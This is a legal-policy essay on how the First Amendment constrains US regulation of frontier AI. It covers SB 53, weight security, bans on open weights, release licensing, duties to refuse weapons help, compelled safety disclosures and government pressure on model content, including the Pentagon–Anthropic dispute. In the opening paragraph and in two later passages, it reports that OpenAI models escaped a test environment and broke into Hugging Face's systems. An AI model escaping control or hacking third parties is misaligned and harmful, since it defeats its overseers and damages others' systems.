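The argument for First Amendment protection is much weaker when a model acts. OpenAI's models used code and text to break into Hugging Face's systems, but human hackers use them too, and the First Amendment is no defence to hacking. The unsupervised crimes and escapes from control in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk are therefore mostly conduct. The speech problem arises mainly with weapons, where the model's contribution may be an explanation.

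### *TikTok v. Garland* and the Chinese threat

In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's US operations or lose access to the American market. TikTok and some of its users sued on free-speech grounds, since about 170 million Americans used the app to post and watch videos. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason for the law, to stop China from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The Court did not rely on the government's other argument, that Beijing could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court left that argument out.

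The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and it concerned a company controlled by a foreign adversary, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. The ruling still suggests how a government could defend a rule on frontier models. Keeping China from getting a dangerous tool is a reason unrelated to any message. But if the government's aim is to stop models from spreading ideas it dislikes, citing China probably won't persuade a court to uphold the rule.

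### A duty to secure weights against theft

This is the easiest of the hard examples to defend. A law that required encryption, limited staff access and regular security tests would regulate how a company stores a file. The company isn't trying to say anything by storing it badly, and a thief has no right to take it. Even if weights were speech, such a law would apply regardless of what the model outputs.

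Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Republican senator Jim Banks has asked the administration to consider how the country could protect model weights from theft by China and others. A duty to secure weights creates legal risk if it is drafted too broadly. A law requiring developers to keep their weights secret in all circumstances would effectively ban open-weight models, so the duty should cover only weights that a developer has chosen to keep private.

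Restrictions on staff are more awkward. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export controls on weights would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The controls could shut out researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. If the rule also stopped colleagues from discussing technical ideas, it would start to restrict speech.

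### A ban on publishing open weights

The government's power to ban the publication of weights depends first on whether they resemble source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that they don't, because people write source code partly for other people to read, while even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers and see what they mean. In this respect weights resemble object code, which the *Bernstein* judges did not rule on.

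Rozenshtein argues that handing over a model's weights does not count as speech just because, as a defender of publication could say, it is the best way to explain how the model works. By that test, nearly everything would be speech. Rozenshtein uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain the padlock, and robbing a bank teaches a lot about bank robbery.

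Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban on publishing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game by calling it object code. And someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, in which case courts would apply intermediate scrutiny. The first exception could be broader than Rozenshtein suggests. He notes that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights, but researchers who want to alter a model or keep their questions private often do need them.

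Other groups expect courts to be stricter with the government. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits bans on publishing open models. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) advised officials to tailor any rule to the First Amendment. EFF, which represented Bernstein, compares limits on access to AI models with the old limits on encryption.

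If a court applied the First Amendment, the government would want intermediate scrutiny. *Corley* would support its argument, because a ban could target what the weights let people do. Developers would reply that the ban still depends on content, because a model is dangerous partly because of what it can explain. The government's case would be strongest for a model much more capable than any already public. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is free to download, so a ban on publishing an equally capable American model would restrict Americans while protecting almost nobody.

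Protecting the publication of model weights as speech can conflict directly with staying ahead of China. If a company published the weights of the best American model, every Chinese developer could get them, whereas a theft might give them to only one. If the Constitution protects publication, Congress could punish a company for guarding its weights carelessly but couldn't stop it from giving them away. Export rules already exempt widely disseminated software, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The exemption reflects First Amendment values, but it could subject a developer who releases a model to everyone to looser rules than one who sells supervised access to it.

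The conflict is milder now because the leading American companies keep their best models private for commercial reasons. It also depends on whether the lead that matters is in capability or in adoption. According to an August letter published by Microsoft (2026), the country's leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. On that view, publishing good American weights could win customers back from Chinese open models. Publishing the best weights would still give away the lead in capability, so a company or government that wants both leads should publish models somewhat behind the frontier.

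Strong protection for speech could also lead the government to adopt worse rules. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that someone using a language model is both speaker and listener, and that Congress probably can't control how ordinary people use one. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that courts will accept this, but predicts that if they did, the government would instead stop companies from training such models. That would slow American developers far more than a limit on publication. The prediction may be too confident, since Congress often does nothing, but officials who fear a dangerous model are unlikely to give up after losing one way to restrict it.

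### A power to block release

A company that offers a new model to the public is giving people access to answers, so a power to block the release looks a lot like a licence to publish. The Supreme Court described the safeguards that such licences need in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Together with later cases, it requires roughly the following:

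- Clear standards limit what officials may reject.
- Officials decide within a short, fixed period.
- If they refuse, they must go to court and prove their case.
- The court rules promptly.

The full list applies to licences based on content. For a content-neutral permit, such as one for a large gathering in a park, the Court has since required only adequate standards and a chance of judicial review. A security test required of every model above a compute threshold might be treated like such a permit. But if officials refuse a release because the model can provide too much information about pathogens, their decision is based on content.

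Commerce's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had few of these safeguards. It came in a confidential letter, took effect immediately and required a licence for any foreign national to use the models. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the order cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but it covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it was the first government action to suspend general access to a model.

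The essay also questions whether a foreigner who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an "export", because the user never sees the weights. Export officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing in part that the models are "informational materials". Anthropic restored access to Fable eight days later, so the dispute may never produce a useful precedent.

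The government's best precedent for restricting speech in a true emergency is its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act restricted such information wherever it came from. Judge Robert Warren stopped publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay it. Six months later the government dropped the case because a newspaper had printed similar information, and the magazine then ran the article.

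Warren's ruling shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint if the possible harm is large enough, but it is weak authority because no appeals court reviewed it. The government could argue that a frontier model is more dangerous than the article because it can answer follow-up questions and correct an attacker's mistakes. The developer could respond that Warren blocked only a few pages about one weapon, while an order against a model would also block millions of harmless answers. A court would probably ask why the developer couldn't remove the dangerous ability and release the rest, or sell the model only to vetted customers.

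A deadline that protects speech would also help avoid losing ground to China, because it limits delay. Suppose officials had 30 days to test a model, after which the company could release it unless a judge agreed that it was too dangerous. A nervous official couldn't delay the release indefinitely by doing nothing. Senate negotiators have discussed a blocking power that companies could challenge in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), though the developer may then have to bring the lawsuit.

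### A duty to refuse help with mass-casualty weapons

If Congress required frontier models to refuse to help anyone make a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the rule would be content-based because it would depend on an answer's content. If the First Amendment protects those answers, courts would apply strict scrutiny. The government's interest in preventing mass murder is clearly compelling, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is narrowly tailored.

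Some help with violence falls outside the First Amendment. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it meant to help criminals. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person plans a violent federal crime. Neither fits a chatbot well, because its developer usually doesn't know who is asking or why. A duty to block such help would apply to a curious student's request as well as a terrorist's.

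*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a stronger precedent for the government. The Supreme Court applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. But the law covered people who knowingly worked with listed groups, and the Court emphasized that independent speech remained legal.

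Suppose people ask a model 10 million biology questions a day, and 10 come from would-be attackers. A filter that refuses 99 percent of dangerous questions and 1 percent of harmless ones would stop nearly all 10, but it would also block about 100,000 legitimate answers. If the filter targeted only detailed steps for making and spreading a weapon, and wrongly refused 0.01 percent of harmless questions, it would block about 1,000. A court would be much more likely to uphold a duty that required only the second filter, because that duty would be more narrowly tailored.

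Penalties affect how widely developers filter their models' answers. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* warns that broad liability for harmful advice would make companies restrict some of the information users find most useful. Fining developers for each dangerous answer but not for wrongful refusals would push them to filter more widely. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting developers that took reasonable precautions and by copying SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere.

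Congress could also leave the wording of refusals to developers and only require them to test for dangerous abilities and follow their own published policies. Under *Moody*, a company that chooses to refuse weapons questions is probably exercising its editorial judgment, so the government would be restricting much less speech. But a careless developer could promise very little, as it can under SB 53. A narrow duty covering only operational help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would address this, and it has a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny.

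## Whether developers can be made to publish safety information

The lightest safety rules require companies to publish information, but the First Amendment also protects a right to stay silent. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld that right for a New Hampshire driver who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. It has since said that the right extends to companies and to statements of fact. Applied strictly, the right would make requirements for ingredient lists and drug warnings very hard to defend, so courts apply a more lenient standard to commercial speech.

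### Three tests for compelled speech

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the state wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court sided with the state on this point because an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding a fact that customers need. *Central Hudson* (1980) set a stricter test for commercial speech, and strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech.

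| Test | What triggers it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | A required commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
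| Strict scrutiny | Required speech that is not commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, most disclosure laws survive when judges apply the *Zauderer* test. The outcome of a case therefore often depends on which test the judge applies, and judges disagree about how to choose.

One dispute is over what counts as commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, also includes legally required facts about a product for sale. It used this broader definition in 2025 to uphold, two to one, an Oregon law on drug prices. According to PYMNTS, the law covers drugs that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price, and requires their manufacturers to send revenue and pricing data to the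 state.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI attacked that ruling in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The company argued that if a state can demand any fact that would help buyers, it could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work. xAI thinks the lenient tests apply only when a company has chosen to advertise. If the company has said nothing, xAI argues, a disclosure law forces it to speak and should face strict scrutiny.

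Judges also disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. The Ninth Circuit has applied it to warnings that correct no misleading advertisement, such as a notice in Berkeley, California, about radiation from phones carried in pockets. xAI and a minority of judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. The Supreme Court may soon consider a related question, because the drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon ruling, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the companies are asking whether intermediate scrutiny is enough whenever a reporting duty aims to correct "product-specific" gaps in what buyers know.

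In June 2026 the Supreme Court invited the federal government to comment on the drug companies' petition, which it does for only about a dozen petitions each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*). A broad ruling for the companies could damage AI disclosure laws more than any court opinion about AI so far.

### Why some disclosure laws fail

California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services including abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

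The Court also rejected a notice for unlicensed centres, saying that a disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". Opponents of SB 53 could quote that phrase, because a catastrophe as the statute defines it has not yet happened. The state could answer that at least the loss of control is real, because OpenAI's models have already escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

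In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar categories. The court suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing terms of service and moderation policies. But the reports would also have revealed the company's opinions on controversial questions, such as whether it regards posts about election fraud as misinformation, an example from the court quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

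*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a more worrying precedent for AI safety laws. California would have required online services to report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and how they would reduce it. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on" the danger, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential. A duty to assess catastrophic risk also makes a company write about harm its product might do. However, the harmful content in *NetChoice* was mostly lawful speech, so the state was in effect asking companies to decide which speech was unfit for children. A developer doesn't have to judge speech to test whether its model can break into a computer.

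Scientific disagreement can also lead a court to block a disclosure requirement. The Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's phone notice despite a dispute over the danger, but it later rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Researchers disagree at least as much about the risks of AI. A state that made every chatbot carry a warning that it might help kill thousands of people would probably lose in court, but SB 53 doesn't require such a warning.

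### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, another California law, took effect on January 1, 2026. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a lawsuit over it may settle how courts treat disclosure laws that do. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and roughly how large they are
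- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer cleaned the data, and why
- whether it used synthetic data, which a company generates for training instead of collecting.

The law has no size threshold and applies retroactively to systems released since January 2022. It contains no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

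xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law forces it to speak and that the legislature's real aim was to influence what models say by exposing supposed bias in their data. It also made a property claim. Its datasets are trade secrets, it said, so making it describe them in public takes private property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company said AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". Finally, it called the law unconstitutionally vague, partly because the statute does not define "dataset".

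The property claim gets stronger as the state demands more detail. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and that OpenAI's was especially general. If such summaries satisfy the law, xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal anything valuable. The company has a better argument about older models, since a developer that collected data in 2022 had little reason to expect it would have to describe that data later.

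On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might check whether a developer trained its model on medical data. Bernal gave little weight to the claim about bias because the passage xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute.

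Bernal said he might be inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. Under that test, he could not yet tell whether the summaries would be useful to consumers or whether the state was asking for more than it needed, so he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI lost at this stage mainly because it had not yet proved enough, and it may find the evidence later.

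xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, much the same worry that xAI raised with Rolex. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeal ends, and developers must keep posting summaries in the meantime.

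Some free-speech advocates side with California. The Knight Institute, which litigates First Amendment cases, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure laws help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. In a brief filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It also points out that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets.

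Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI in its lawsuit against California could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a nonprofit, expects California to win. But if it wins only under intermediate scrutiny, companies will still have a good enough argument to sue over the next law, and a judge might suspend that law for months while models improve. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less harm to SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

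xAI has also gone to court in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, it sued to stop the state's attorney general from enforcing the Colorado AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. The discrimination assessments in the 2024 version of that act call for a more debatable judgement than a list of datasets does.

### Why forecasts are harder to defend than facts

The Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from forecasts in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

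The Ninth Circuit majority let California keep requiring companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions from suppliers and customers, because those emissions depend on what third parties do, and found that this part of the law would probably fail.

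The requirement to publish risk reports also failed in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. The majority called some of this "subjective ideological assessments".

AI companies' statements differ in a comparable way. Anyone with the company's records can check the statement "we first used this dataset in March 2025". The statement "the risk that this model helps someone make a biological weapon is acceptable" combines a forecast with a judgement about how much risk society should accept. Two companies could get the same results from the same tests on the same model, and one might honestly put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand while the other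 put it at one in a million. Either number would be hard to call "purely factual", and a company that has to publish one is taking a side in a public argument.

The ruling is preliminary and came from a divided panel, and WilmerHale expects further review. It is still the closest precedent for SB 53's risk assessments, and much of it supports challenges to them.

### How the tests apply to SB 53

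**Publishing a safety framework.** California can rely on the suggestion in *X Corp.* that a state may require a company to publish policies it already has. The framework describes how the company handles its own product, and the company chooses the words and the danger levels. But a developer with no such policy must write one and organise it around the state's definition of catastrophic risk. An executive who thinks the danger is imaginary could fairly object to that, but the law lets the company state that view in the framework and sets no safety standard for it to endorse. This duty will probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

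**Publishing risk assessments.** The required summaries of risk assessments include facts, such as which tests the company ran and whether outsiders took part. Their conclusions, however, are forecasts that depend partly on what people outside the company will do with the model, much as supply-chain emissions depend on other companies.

It's also unclear whether these summaries help customers choose a model. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a model handles patient records well. The chance that a stranger will use the same model to grow a virus hardly affects the hospital's choice, because it bears little more of that risk than anyone else. A court might therefore decide that the summaries have too little to do with a transaction to count as commercial speech.

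California can point to a 2001 decision in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld a rule requiring lamp makers to label products containing mercury and explain how to dispose of them. That information protects many people besides the buyer. California can also argue that customers have a business reason to care about a model's dangerous abilities, because everyone who used Fable lost access for about three weeks when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

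If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state would find it hardest to justify making companies tell the public. SB 53 already has a confidential channel to the state, and a challenger could call that a less restrictive way to get the same information. The state would have to show that outside readers add something, for example by finding mistakes in a company's tests that a small state office would miss.

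SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is the easiest of its reporting duties to defend. A report that a model escaped from its test environment on a certain day is a statement of fact about the company's own operations, much like a factory's accident report. Because the report goes to officials in confidence, the company doesn't have to deliver a message to its customers or reveal its methods to competitors. xAI's lawyers drew a similar distinction when they argued that the Oregon ruling should not control the AB 2013 case because Oregon's law requires reports to the government, while AB 2013 requires public disclosure.

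Confidentiality does not entirely remove the problem. *NetChoice* involved confidential reports, and the Oregon agency can publish much of what it receives. SB 53's regular summaries of risk from internal use of models are more exposed to legal challenge than its incident reports, because the summaries require a company to assess what might go wrong.

**The ban on false statements.** A state can ban misleading advertising outright, so California has a strong legal basis for punishing a developer that lies about safety tests in its marketing. It may also punish a company that misrepresents whether it follows its published framework. But the ban covers any materially misleading statement by a developer about catastrophic risk from its models, which could include an essay by its chief executive on AI policy.

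In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that the First Amendment never protects false statements. A prosecutor who pursued an executive for saying the danger was exaggerated would have to contend with that ruling. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should prevent most such cases, though a cautious company might still say less.

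### Companies already publish these documents

Supporters of disclosure laws often reply that the leading developers publish this kind of information anyway. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites safety or technical documents on recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also cites a frontier AI framework that xAI published on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. Popular AI adds that xAI, under AB 2013, has posted a training-data summary that names broad categories such as public internet data.

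Developers already publish safety information voluntarily, which is good evidence that the duties are not very burdensome and that a company can meet them without giving away trade secrets. It doesn't settle the speech question, because a company that publishes by choice is also free to stop. Voluntary publication can even help someone challenging the duties in court. The judges in the climate case thought California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead of requiring it, and the industry's current practice makes that alternative look realistic.

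The state's best answer is that voluntary disclosure is least reliable when it matters most. A company that has published reassuring results for two years may not publish them for a model that did badly on safety tests.

### Drafting choices that lower the legal risk

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to tie each disclosure to a product and how the company develops or uses it, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For a frontier model, a law could require the developer to publish which dangerous abilities it tested for, who ran the tests, what the results were and which safeguards it switched on. The developer could confidentially give the state its estimate of the remaining risk. The public would not see that estimate, but outside experts could make their own from the published results.

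Legislators also need evidence that a disclosure will do some good. In the climate case, the judges credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report their own. They rejected California's claim that companies were misleading the public, because the state had not shown that this happened routinely. The state also had no relevant evidence that supply-chain reports reduced emissions. Sponsors of an AI bill could compile a record of real incidents, missing or inconsistent safety reports, and cases in which outsiders found a danger by reading what a company had published. They should also be careful how they describe the bill's purpose, because xAI used a single supporter's remark about biased data to argue that AB 2013 was an attempt to shape what models say.

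The climate litigation shows why a bill should state that each duty survives if a court strikes down another. The trial judge must now decide whether the requirement on supply-chain emissions can be separated from the rest of its law. If it can't, California may lose the emissions reports that the appeals court was willing to allow. In an AI law, a clear severability clause would make it easier for a court to strike down the duty to publish risk assessments and keep the duty to report incidents.

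Letting companies redact trade secrets weakens the property claim that xAI brought against AB 2013, but a company can also use redaction to hide an embarrassing result. A law could require companies to give the full text to a state official, who could challenge a redaction without publishing anything.

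## Government pressure on what models say

An official who controls a company's audits, contracts or release dates can influence what its models say without any law that mentions speech. Suppose the head of a safety agency complains that a chatbot is unfair to the president, a week before deciding whether the chatbot's next version passes a test. The official hasn't ordered anything, but the company may well change the answers. The concern in premise 5 about giving officials power over speech therefore applies even to rules that look neutral on paper.

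### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment lets officials criticise what a company publishes and try to change its mind, but not threaten the company. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped serving gun groups.

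The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's power over the listener, what the official said, and whether the listener took it as a threat.

Vullo could lawfully have pursued every violation she allegedly offered to overlook. An AI regulator could make similar offers if the rules were so detailed that most companies occasionally broke one. The NRA's claim for damages failed in 2025, when an appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

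*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, made such pressure harder to challenge. Biden administration officials had urged social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and two states and five users sought a court order to stop the officials. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before the officials urged them to, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that the officials had caused past removals or would cause new ones.

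Chatbot users would have at least as much trouble proving the cause of a refusal. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, OpenAI revised its public rules for model behaviour to put more weight on answering controversial questions. It denied that it was trying to please the administration. The denial may be true, and no user could easily disprove it. The developer is better placed to know why it changed its rules and to sue, but it also has the most to lose from a fight with its regulator.

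### How a safety regulator could influence content

| Power | How an official could misuse it | Why misuse is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Demand more records from a company whose answers offend | Every audit requires some judgement about what to examine |
| Auditors' licences | Hint that an auditor who passes the company may lose its licence | The threat goes to the auditor, not the developer |
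| Government contracts | Cancel a contract, or make different answers a condition | Agencies are free to choose their suppliers |
| Release dates | Ask for one more round of tests | Extra tests are sometimes necessary |

Control over release dates is probably the strongest of these powers. Suppose a new model will earn $20 million a day and an official can delay it by 30 days without giving reasons. The delay would cost the company $600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an answer that offends the official will lead to the delay, the expected cost is $60 million. Changing a few political answers costs almost nothing, so the company would probably change them before anyone asked.

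Under the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, CAISI would license private organisations to audit large developers and judge whether their plans reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence if its methods were obsolete or it seriously lacked independence.

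The libertarian Cato Institute worries that licensing could let the industry capture its auditors, but it also thinks private auditors could protect politically disfavoured companies from officials who "cry wolf" about safety. Auditors would offer some protection, because an official would have to influence the auditor as well. However, an auditor that needs CAISI's licence to stay in business might give in quickly, and *Vullo* was about pressure on a third party.

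Officials can also have too much discretion when there is no safety statute. Cato describes the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as closer to an "informal, ad hoc evaluation process" than to an impartial system with rules known in advance. Anthropic was suing the government at the time. The order was confidential, so outsiders had little way to check whether it was retaliation, and the lawsuit alone doesn't show that it was. A statute with clear criteria would have given them less reason for suspicion.

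### Pressure from both parties

*Vullo* and *Murthy* were about officials in Democratic administrations. Republican officials have since pressured AI companies more directly. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might violate the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a court would be unlikely to punish it, but answering the letter still takes lawyers' time.

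The same month, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay the cost of replacing its model.

The government has a good defence of this order because it is a customer and may choose what it buys, which includes rejecting a model that moralises to its staff. But "neutral" is a vague standard, and a developer that trains one model for everyone may change the answers it gives the public to keep federal contracts. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups that received money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the money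 paid for. A court might apply the same reasoning if an agency refused to buy a neutral model because of what the company's public chatbot says.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to bar the federal government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also wants Americans to have a way to seek redress when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate what information the platforms provide. The proposals are sensible but cover only federal officials, so they would not restrain a state attorney general like Bailey. An official could also avoid the ban by citing national security. Trump and the Pentagon had done much the same a few weeks earlier, according to a federal judge in California.

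### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what the government can do to an AI company through procurement, although it began over military uses of Claude rather than Claude's political answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

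Amodei argued for such limits in a long essay in January 2026 and an interview in February. On February 24, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

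Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with the company, including non-military business. He made the formal designation on March 3 under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended these measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) has excerpts on the speech claim. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

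| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | A government-wide ban, a boycott by contractors and a designation under one law | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the other law |
| Main reason for them | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Evidence from the timing | The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and acted the day after Amodei's statement | Anthropic had advocated limits for years, and the Pentagon acted only when talks failed |
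| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The majority's account is plausible for the measure it reviewed. A customer can reasonably drop a supplier that refuses an important term, whatever the supplier says in public. The America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The majority noted a dispute over whether the restrictions barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

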